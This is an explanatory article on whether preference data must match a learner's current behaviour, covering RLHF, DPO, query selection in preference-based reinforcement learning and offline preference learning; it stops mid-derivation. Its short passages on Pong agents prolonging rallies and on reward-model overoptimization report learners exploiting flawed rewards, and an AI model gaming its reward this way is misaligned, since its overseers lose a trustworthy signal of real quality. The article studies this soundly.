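# Whether preference data must be relevant to the learner's current behaviour

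## What makes a preference comparison relevant to a learner

In preference-based training, a judge, either a person or another AI model, marks the better of two behaviours in the same task. A training procedure then adjusts the AI system so that behaviour like the better one becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF from early work on control problems, through text summarisation and instruction following, to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down an exact rule of success, because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to say what makes an answer good.

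Every comparison takes a judge's time or computer time, so developers have to choose which ones to collect. They can look for excellent responses and reliable judges, and collect as many comparisons as the budget allows. They can also require the compared behaviours to resemble the system's current behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much this resemblance adds when the responses are already good, the judgments accurate and the comparisons plentiful.

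A teacher who wants to improve a twelve-year-old pupil's essays shows her two essays by professional historians and explains that one is better because it weighs its archival sources more carefully. The verdict is correct, both essays are excellent, and the teacher could find hundreds of such pairs. But the pupil does not use sources yet, and her paragraphs run into each other. Although she may learn something from the historians, a verdict on two of her own drafts would bear on a choice she will face again next week.

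### Policies, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action a system might take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, $x$, and the action is a whole response, $y$, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long responses therefore have very small probabilities even when they are typical of the model. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$.

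A preference comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The rejected response advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and let the professor deal with it.

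The label records only which response won. To learn from it, most methods assume that every response has a hidden reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the judge's choice depends on the difference between two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, makes this precise:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_c)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_c)} + e^{r^*(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_r)\big)$$

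The left-hand side is the probability that the judge picks $y_c$ over $y_r$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a comparison gives information only about the difference between the rewards, not about how good either response is in absolute terms.

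The model also allows for honest inconsistency. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows if the judge perceives each reward with random error from a particular distribution and picks the response whose reward looks higher. When two responses are nearly equal in merit, even a conscientious judge labels them almost at random.

### Two routes from a comparison to a changed policy

The older route goes through a reward model, $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable parameters $\phi$ that gives any prompt and response a score. Developers fit it by minimising

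$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the comparisons in the dataset. The loss falls as the model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning follows. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual goal is the KL-regularised objective:

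$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the learner, with parameters $\theta$, and $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the average is taken over responses the learner generates. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the learner's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

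In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that the penalty keeps the learner near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in what it writes. Without the penalty, the learner could move to responses unlike any in the comparisons. The comparisons would then be less relevant to its behaviour, and the reward model's scores may be unreliable.

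The objective has an exact solution for a given reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. How far the reweighting can go depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose judges favour one response over another two times in three. Its probability relative to its rival then grows by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$, which is about a thousand for $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{30}$ for $\beta = 0.01$. Only a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays out of reach altogether.

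The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the comparisons. With $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio between the learner's probability and the reference policy's, it is:

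$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_c)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_r)}\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more likely the learner is to give a response than the reference policy is. The loss falls when this ratio rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

RLHF uses the compared responses to train a reward model, then trains the learner on responses it generates itself. DPO trains the learner directly on the compared responses by shifting their probabilities. The original DPO recipe therefore has the reference policy write both responses before judges label them. For public datasets whose responses came from an unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, to reduce the distribution shift between the data and that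 policy.

### Quality, quantity and relevance

People who call preference data good may mean any of several things. Response quality is how good the compared responses are in themselves, and it is high in the historians' essays. Label accuracy is how often the label matches the preference it is meant to record. The gap is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. These three can vary independently. For example, the gap can be small between two excellent essays and large between two poor ones. Some developers aim for a large gap, and Lambert describes datasets that pair a large model's output with a tiny model's.

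Quantity is the number of comparisons. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists public collections that range from 20,000 comparisons in WebGPT, a set of rated answers to questions, to roughly a million in Open-Hermes-Preferences, which AI models generated. Another of the collections, SHP, has 385,000 preferences over text written entirely by people rather than language models.

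Relevance is different because it depends on which learner is being trained. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, responses written by the model aya-3B served as on-policy data for training aya-3B itself but as off-policy data for training another model, EuroLLM-9B.

Researchers measure relevance in three main ways, which sometimes give different results. The simplest is to record who produced the responses, but this is coarse because another model may well write something the learner could also have written.

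A finer measure is the probability of a response under the learner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, a study of models that misdescribe images, count a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference policy exceeds a small constant. A fixed threshold on raw probability is hard on long responses, as the example of the 100 tokens suggests. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

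$$w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. A response whose tokens each have a probability of one half now scores 0.5 at any length. The score still varied a good deal among responses that the learner had itself just written, because a language model is more certain of its wording on some prompts than on others. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the probability that a randomly sampled token would have at that position on average. This brings the learner's own responses closer to a common weight.

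The remaining measure is recency. A learner changes as it trains, and Gao and colleagues count responses from its own starting version as off-policy once training has changed it. Similarly, the pupil's drafts from two years ago are her own work but no longer show how she writes. Theorists also study coverage, the corresponding property of a whole dataset, as in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026).

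Relevance may matter even when a learner handles the comparisons perfectly. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) shows that a model's performance on a fixed set of responses can differ from its performance on the responses it generates in use whenever the two sets have different distributions. Similarly, a pupil can learn to pick the better of two historians every time without changing how they write.

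These properties are difficult to separate in practice because they tend to vary together. A stronger model's responses are usually both better than the learner's and less like them. Two responses from the same learner are often close in quality, and under the Bradley-Terry model a small quality gap makes their labels noisy. Comparing on-policy with off-policy data may therefore change four things at once. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) partly addresses this. Its datasets draw prompts from one source but differ in whether each response in a pair came from the initial model or from the same model after 800 or 4,000 training steps. A single preference model scores every pair, which holds the judge constant, but response quality can still rise with the number of training steps.

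### Fresh responses and fresh judgements

A comparison contains two responses and a judgement, and either the responses or the judgement may be out of date. RLHF with PPO produces new responses throughout training, but scores them with a reward model that developers may have fitted only once, to comparisons collected beforehand. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) stresses this point. In that case, the judge has seen none of the new responses, and the reward model extends old verdicts to them. In the school example, an assistant who has studied the teacher's verdicts on historians now marks the pupil's drafts. The drafts are as relevant as they could be, but the quality of the marks depends on how much the teacher's verdicts about archival sources reveal about good paragraphing.

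Tajwar and colleagues found that training on fresh responses from the learner generally worked better than imitating good responses purely offline. They call this surprising because both approaches start from the same comparisons. If the finding holds, some of the benefit of relevance comes from training the learner on its own output, without any new information from judges.

Other methods refresh both the responses and the judgements. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current learner writes two responses at each training step, a second language model picks the better one, and a DPO update follows immediately. This is affordable with an AI judge but would cost too much with human judges. According to Gao and colleagues, it is also possible to collect new judgements on old responses, but this is rare.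 Doing so can make the labels more accurate, but the responses remain just as different from what the learner currently writes.

Papers use "online" in different senses, which obscures this distinction. Gao and colleagues call training online if judgements are available while it runs. *BPO* (2024) uses the word for training on responses from intermediate versions of the learner, and keeps "on-policy" for methods that consistently use responses from the current version.

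### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong version of the case for relevance is that comparisons far from the learner's behaviour teach it almost nothing, however good or numerous they are. Zhang and colleagues argue for something close to this. They reason that if the reference policy would never give the chosen response, the KL penalty becomes infinite for any learner that does, and the comparison's weight in the DPO update shrinks to zero.

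The argument is weaker than it looks. Ordinary language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, and with a low $\beta$ the optimal policy can raise a tiny probability enormously. The weight vanishes only if the reference probability falls towards zero while the learner's stays fixed. DPO normally starts with the learner and the reference policy identical, so at the start both ratios in the loss equal one for every response, common or rare, and the weight has not vanished. How the weight changes afterwards depends on the course of training, so the strong claim needs experimental support.

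If a learner improved markedly from responses it would hardly ever write, that would refute the strong claim that preference data must be relevant to the learner's current behaviour. Zhou and colleagues report results that point this way. They used DPO to train two models on about 63,000 comparisons between responses from other models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. They then tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's. After a correction for length, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 9.5% to 20.6%, while that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose only from 26.0% to 28.2%. The Mistral model clearly learned a good deal from off-policy data, but the responses may not have been very improbable for it, so a decisive test has to measure how likely the learner was to write the responses as well as where they came from.

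*CroCo* comes closer to supporting the strong claim. When EuroLLM-9B trained on pairs from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on its own responses had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes this difference to where the responses came from, not to data quality. However, aya-3B is the smaller model, so the level of its responses relative to the learner may also have contributed.

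The weak claim is that, other things being equal, a learner gains more from relevant comparisons than from distant ones, though it may still learn something from the distant ones. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this claim by keeping the same comparisons and labels but giving more weight to pairs that were likely under the current learner. AlpacaEval 2 results rose from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3. Scores on MT-bench, another test of conversational ability, barely changed. This is decent evidence for the weak claim, although likely responses may also differ from unlikely ones in style or fluency.

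Evidence against the weak claim would have to show that less relevant data works at least as well as more relevant data of equal quality and quantity. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that a fixed dataset sometimes works better than the learner's own responses, and proposes that learners benefit from diverse data early in preference training and from high-quality data later. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) emphasizes data quality and warns that heavy reliance on on-policy data can make training unstable. Relevance may also be limiting, since *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that methods that learn from the learner's current output remain limited by what the learner produces.

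If the strong claim holds, a developer with many comparisons from an older or unrelated model can use almost none of them, and collecting more of the same kind will not help. If only the weak claim holds, each of these comparisons is less useful, but enough of them might make up for a shortage of comparisons closer to the learner's current behaviour. The number needed may vary from case to case. Tajwar and colleagues found fresh responses most useful when the reference policy rarely gave the best responses. When it already gave them often, offline training could be enough.

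## Choosing which behaviour of a simulated robot or game player to ask about

The case for relevant comparisons began with experiments on simulated robots and video games, five years before ChatGPT. These settings suit the question because they have a true score. Researchers can hide the score from the learner and use it both to generate perfectly accurate labels and to measure how well the trained learner performs. Inaccurate labels therefore can't explain a learner's failure.

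Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game players from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The policy chose an action at every moment, such as how hard to turn each joint of a robot. A judge watched two clips and picked the better one, called them a tie, or declined to compare them. A request for one such judgement is called a query.

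Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The second cut pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to the judge. The third refitted the reward model to the judge's answers, and the first process then used the updated model. The reward model scored individual moments, and the system compared two clips by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their total scores.

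With only 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true score across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour, although no score existed for that task.

### What happened when all the labels came first

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one version, they gathered every comparison at the start of training. This version used 700 synthetic labels on the robotics tasks and 5,000 on the Atari games, while the others used 700 and 5,500. All the labels agreed with the true score.

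The version with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting a ball past the opponent, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the policy visiting different states as it learns. A reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and a learner that maximises that part can end up behaving in ways that earn a low true reward. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

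The experiment is good evidence that the timing of comparisons matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of quality. The early clips came from an untrained policy, so they were poor as well as old. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins few, so its clips probably showed little about how to win. None of the experiments had judges compare skilled play by another agent before training began. That would have tested whether comparisons of good but unfamiliar behaviour could be as useful as comparisons of the learner's current behaviour.

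The full system did use some early labels. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rate of labelling then fell in proportion to

$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T + 2\times 10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames of experience so far. On Atari, the system began with 500 comparisons and used a similar formula with 5 million in place of 2 million. The rate thus halved after 5 million frames and fell to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule was a compromise, since the learner needs a reasonable reward model from the beginning but also needs new labels when it reaches new states.

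On Atari, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Christiano and colleagues thus discarded old comparisons even if they were accurate. Human judges could not keep exactly to the schedule, and on most games their labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human error may explain some of this, but the paper also suggests that labelling at an uneven rate concentrated the comparisons on a narrow range of states.

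### Why informative queries could be unhelpful

A system that can ask only a few hundred questions should choose them well. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed the judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The idea is that an answer the models already agree on teaches them little. On some tasks, however, this disagreement-based selection worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

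Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the problem's growth since 2017 to a change in the learning algorithms. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from fresh experience, so the clips were automatically recent. PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. This saves a great deal of simulator time, but it also lets the system pick queries from behaviour the learner has since abandoned.

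Suppose a robot fell over in a hundred different ways early in training and now walks with a limp. The reward models' predictions may differ most on the strangest falls, because their training data included few like them. Asking the judge about those falls would improve the models' accuracy over the whole range of possible behaviour. However, the robot no longer falls in those ways, and it would still have no guidance on the limp.

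Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment, and they first demonstrated it on a simple navigation task. An agent had to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The judge preferred whichever clip stayed closer to the goal. Each run allowed eight comparisons of five-step clips. After a random first query, one version of PEBBLE kept choosing queries at random, another chose them by disagreement, and the third chose them only from recent behaviour.

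The queries in the random and disagreement versions were typically about places the current policy did not visit. The version that used recent clips learned much faster. Its reward model penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did, which was useful for an agent that had not yet found the straight path.

### Keeping the queries and the learning together

The full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE. The first is to draw queries at random from a small buffer of the latest trajectories (complete runs of behaviour). The buffer held ten trajectories on most tasks and 30 or 60 on the manipulation tasks, while PEBBLE's query buffer had a listed size of 100. QPA needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between reward models.

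The second change is hybrid replay. PEBBLE's learning algorithm estimates a Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain state. The algorithm normally trains the Q-function on experience drawn evenly from the whole replay buffer. QPA draws half from the whole buffer and half from the recent trajectories, so the Q-function gets more training in the region where the judge has just improved the reward model.

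Finally, QPA cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label. This is data augmentation and has nothing to do with relevance.

Hu and colleagues support the first two changes with an error bound. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits, $r$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. $Q^\pi_r$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ are the policy's exact long-run values under these rewards, and $\hat Q$ is the estimate the algorithm has actually computed. Suppose that, on average over $d^\pi$, the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ and $\hat Q$ differs from $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ by at most $\alpha$. Then

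$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less.

The proof splits the total error into two parts. The gap between $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ and $\hat Q$ is at most $\alpha$ by assumption. The gap between $Q^\pi_r$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ comes from reward errors that add up over time. An error of $\epsilon$ now, $\gamma\epsilon$ at the next step, $\gamma^2\epsilon$ after that, and so on, sums to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the experiments, a reward error can grow a hundredfold. Recent queries are meant to reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid replay is meant to reduce $\alpha$.

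Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the bound. This is the formal version of the argument for relevance, but it has limits. The bound concerns how accurately the algorithm values the current policy. But to improve, a learner has to compare its usual actions with alternatives, and $d^\pi$ covers those only if the policy sometimes tries them. The sum also assumes that the policy's next step follows the same distribution as its present one. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuition, not a tight guarantee.

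### How much recent queries helped

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF on six locomotion tasks and three robotic manipulation tasks. SURF (Jongjin Park and colleagues, 2022) builds on PEBBLE by using the reward model to label extra pairs for which its predictions are already confident. A script labelled every query according to the true score. The table shows selected final results as means and standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds.

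| Task and number of queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker_walk, 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 |
| Walker_walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker_walk, 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 |
| Cheetah_run, 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 | 529 ± 59 |
| Cheetah_run, 140 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 | 648 ± 65 |
| Quadruped_run, 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 |
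| Humanoid_stand, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
| Drawer-open, 3,000 (% success) | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 |

QPA had the highest mean score in all 15 combinations of task and budget that the paper reports. On Walker_walk, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, it scored 672 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. This suggests that making queries more relevant can make up for having far fewer of them.

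The evidence is weaker than this example makes it look. If the standard deviations reflect differences between seeds, the gap between 672 and 571 is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The gap between QPA and PEBBLE at 60 queries is about six standard errors, which is much more convincing. With 150 queries, SURF reached 830, well above QPA's score with 60 and within 32 points of QPA's score with the same number of queries. On Drawer-open, the differences are far smaller than the spread.

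These scores are also for the whole of QPA, so hybrid replay and data augmentation account for some of the gain. Hu and colleagues tested the choice of queries separately on Walker_walk, Walker_run and Cheetah_run. They changed PEBBLE in one way, drawing queries only from recent trajectories. At each round of queries, they also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the chosen clips. This likelihood was low for standard PEBBLE's clips and much higher for the recent ones. The change improved performance considerably on all three tasks.

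This is the clearest early test of relevance. The labels were accurate, the number of queries was the same, and a direct measurement confirmed that the clips had become more relevant. Response quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. A learner's recent behaviour is usually better than its old behaviour, so recent clips may have helped partly because they showed more competent walking. Hu and colleagues also added the three changes to PEBBLE one after another, and found that recent queries helped but that the method needed hybrid replay as well to succeed.

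In a small test, two people labelled 100 comparisons on Cheetah_run, and QPA again learned more from their labels than PEBBLE did. The people preferred standing still to sliding forward on the ground, whereas the scripted judge's labels depended only on speed. As a result, the robot trained on human labels moved more naturally.

### Older behaviour and new behaviour

Some queries about other behaviour might still help the learner find something better than what it does now. Hu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20% or 50% of queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories, and performance on the locomotion tasks declined. They argue that old experience contains high-reward behaviour only by chance, so many of these queries are wasted.

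This result counts against asking about old behaviour, but it is weak evidence about new behaviour, because a replay buffer contains only what the learner has already done, much of it from when the learner was worse. QPA relied for novelty on its learning algorithm, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, and removing that reward hurt performance. The queries also had to differ from each other. A buffer of five trajectories was not always better than one of ten, probably because the clips were too similar for comparisons to be informative.

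Later work has mostly kept the preference for relevant queries while changing how to find them. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure relevance by probability instead of age. They score each stored trajectory by

$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken in state $s_t$ and $\pi$ is the current policy. Trajectories with a below-average score drop out, and those further above average are more likely to supply clips. An old trajectory can therefore still qualify if the learner would act the same way today.

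From these clips, Feng and colleagues select pairs on which several reward models disagree, then group similar pairs and keep one from each group. Their measure of disagreement is meant to exclude pairs of nearly equal merit, whose labels are noisy. With the same number of queries, the method outperformed earlier ones on a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks, and each of the three steps contributed to the improvement. Disagreement thus seems useful for choosing pairs after all, provided the system first restricts the choice to relevant behaviour.

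*PB$^2$* (2025) argues that QPA goes too far in this direction, because asking only about recent behaviour leaves blind spots in the reward model and can trap the learner in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a much better strategy exists. It proposes training a population of agents, which together produce more varied behaviour to ask about. Proximal Policy Exploration (2025) takes a middle course. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), it sends the learner into rarely visited regions close to its current behaviour and balances familiar queries with unfamiliar ones.

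Other methods explore by changing what the learner does. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the learner an extra reward for reaching states that people seem to favour but that it has rarely visited. *UBP2* (2026) learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to plan towards outcomes whose reward is uncertain. It succeeded earlier than its competitors on most of the robotic manipulation tasks tested. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves performance guarantees for a method that explores at random and then picks a batch of informative comparisons.

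Asking about novel behaviour conflicts less with asking about relevant behaviour than the criticism of QPA suggests. If exploration leads the learner to try something new, a clip of the attempt is both novel and recent, so a judgement on it is relevant to the learner's current behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the query budget should go to behaviour that the learner would not produce even while exploring.

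### Asking about a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't try anything new and has to learn from a fixed dataset. A hospital, for example, can't let an untrained system experiment on patients, but it may have records of past treatment. The system can choose only which recordings from the dataset to show the judge. If comparisons had to match the learner's own recent behaviour, learning this way should hardly work.

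Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that asking about previously recorded behaviour can work well. In one experiment, the dataset contained only journeys between random points in an open maze. The system learned to circle the maze anticlockwise from human comparisons of short clips, although no recording showed a complete circuit. In another, the data came from a random controller for a cart with a swinging pole. The random controller balanced the pole for an average of 23 steps out of 200, and the trained system balanced it for 111.

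Before running these tests, Shin and colleagues checked whether standard offline benchmarks needed a learned reward, and found that many did not. On one dataset of a running robot, training with the true reward gave a score of 4,096, and giving every action the same reward gave 3,984. Good performance on such a task is therefore almost no evidence of how useful the comparisons were. On five tasks where the reward did matter, disagreement-based queries beat random ones on four, for example by 93.5 to 78.2 in a small maze, but each result came from only three runs.

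The circling robot is a counterexample to the strong claim if relevance means resemblance to what the learner does at the time. The comparisons showed random journeys, and the robot learned a skill that none of them contained. But the short movements within those journeys were relevant to the final behaviour. Offline algorithms generally keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the robot built its circuit from movements like those the judge had seen.

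This suggests asking instead about behaviour that the learner might end up with. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) does this with a simulator learned from the records. The method trains several reward models on the answers so far and finds the best policy for each, any of which could be optimal given the data so far. It then simulates these policies and asks the judge about two trajectories on which the reward models disagree. It avoids states where the simulator is unreliable, because an answer about an impossible future would be useless.

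In a simulation of patients with sepsis, this method needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of optimal performance on a 100-point scale, while choosing uncertain pairs directly from the records took about 642. On four simpler tasks, it also needed fewer comparisons than either way of sampling the records. Better queries did not fully make up for the lack of new experience, since a method that could act in the real environment needed only about 75 comparisons on the sepsis task.

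Pace and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to draw queries from simulated runs rather than from the records. When queries come from the records, the error bound contains a term for how badly the recorded comparisons cover the optimal policy, and this term can be very large. Using simulated runs of plausible policies removes the term, although the records must still cover good behaviour well enough for the simulator to be accurate. In a small test environment, the number of comparisons needed generally rose as the recorded behaviour got worse. The exception was a dataset of purely optimal behaviour, which had too little variety for the system to learn a reward easily.

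Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, go further, using only ten queries per task. They too train several reward models, but then calculate the long-run value each one implies for the recorded trajectories. They show the judge the two trajectories whose difference in value varies most across the models. Reward models can differ in many details that don't affect which policy is best, and this rule tends to ignore those details.

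In one comparison, Yang and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing queries. Averaged over seven manipulation tasks, random queries scored about 58, disagreement-based queries 57 and the new rule 83. The largest gains were on the hardest tasks. On one that involved sweeping an object, the scores were 29, 18 and 79. All the queries came from the same fixed dataset, so the gains came from choosing queries whose answers could change the choice of policy, not from using more recent behaviour.

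These results narrow the explanation that Hu and colleagues gave for the failure of disagreement-based queries. They are consistent with the view that, when queries are scarce, it is a mistake to aim for a reward model that is accurate everywhere. But recent behaviour is only one guide to where accuracy matters. It works well for a learner that improves in small steps, because its next policy will resemble its current one. A system that learns offline can move a long way from its starting point, so the plausible final policies are a better guide for it.

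Even a comparison of the right behaviour may not show which actions the learner should change. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges compare whole clips, while most algorithms use the learned scores for single actions. A label does not show whether a clip won because of its first action or its last. *PAWS* therefore scores whole clips and updates the policy on them, which improved results on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks with fixed preference data. Collecting more recent clips would not remove this part of the mismatch between comparisons and learning, because it comes from the length of behaviour each label describes.

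## How a reward model goes out of date as the language model changes

Developers of language models usually collect the comparisons for a reward model before reinforcement learning begins, using responses from a model trained to imitate example answers. That model then becomes the learner. The comparisons are highly relevant at first because they compare the learner's own responses, but they become less relevant as training changes how the learner responds.

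After a while, the reward model's scores often keep rising even though people judge that the responses have stopped improving or become worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, and something similar happened with the Pong players that only learned to prolong rallies. The KL penalty delays overoptimization but also limits how far the learner can improve. Developers can collect new comparisons at intervals, as Meta did for Llama 2, but human judgements are slow and expensive. Collecting a larger batch at the beginning would be simpler, but whether it would work depends on why the reward model goes wrong.

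### Why a larger batch of old comparisons may not help

Suppose the usefulness of an answer depends only on its length. The true reward is $6x - x^2$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words, so answers improve up to 300 words and get worse after that. The starting model writes answers of up to 200 words, with all lengths equally common. The developer's reward model can only be a straight line, and fitting it to these answers by least squares gives $4x + \tfrac{2}{3}$. Within this range, the line is never off by more than two thirds, and it ranks every pair of answers correctly.

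Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards longer answers. Between 400 and 600 words, the true reward falls from 8 to 0, while the line's score rises from about 17 to 25. The best straight line for this range would have a slope of −4 per 100 words instead of +4, so the developer's line ranks every pair of answers in this range in the wrong order. A million more comparisons of short answers would still give a slope of +4.

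The reward model in this example is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere. Collecting more data can't correct this. If the developer fitted a quadratic curve instead, short answers would be enough in principle. Errors would then come only from noisy labels and limited data, and more comparisons of short answers would reduce them.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument about RLHF in general. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on comparisons between responses from a policy $\pi$. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy $\pi_0$, fitting the reward model yields the parameters $\phi_{\text{old}}$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_0}$. The current learner $\pi_\theta$ needs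 the parameters $\phi_{\text{new}}$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi_{\text{new}})$$

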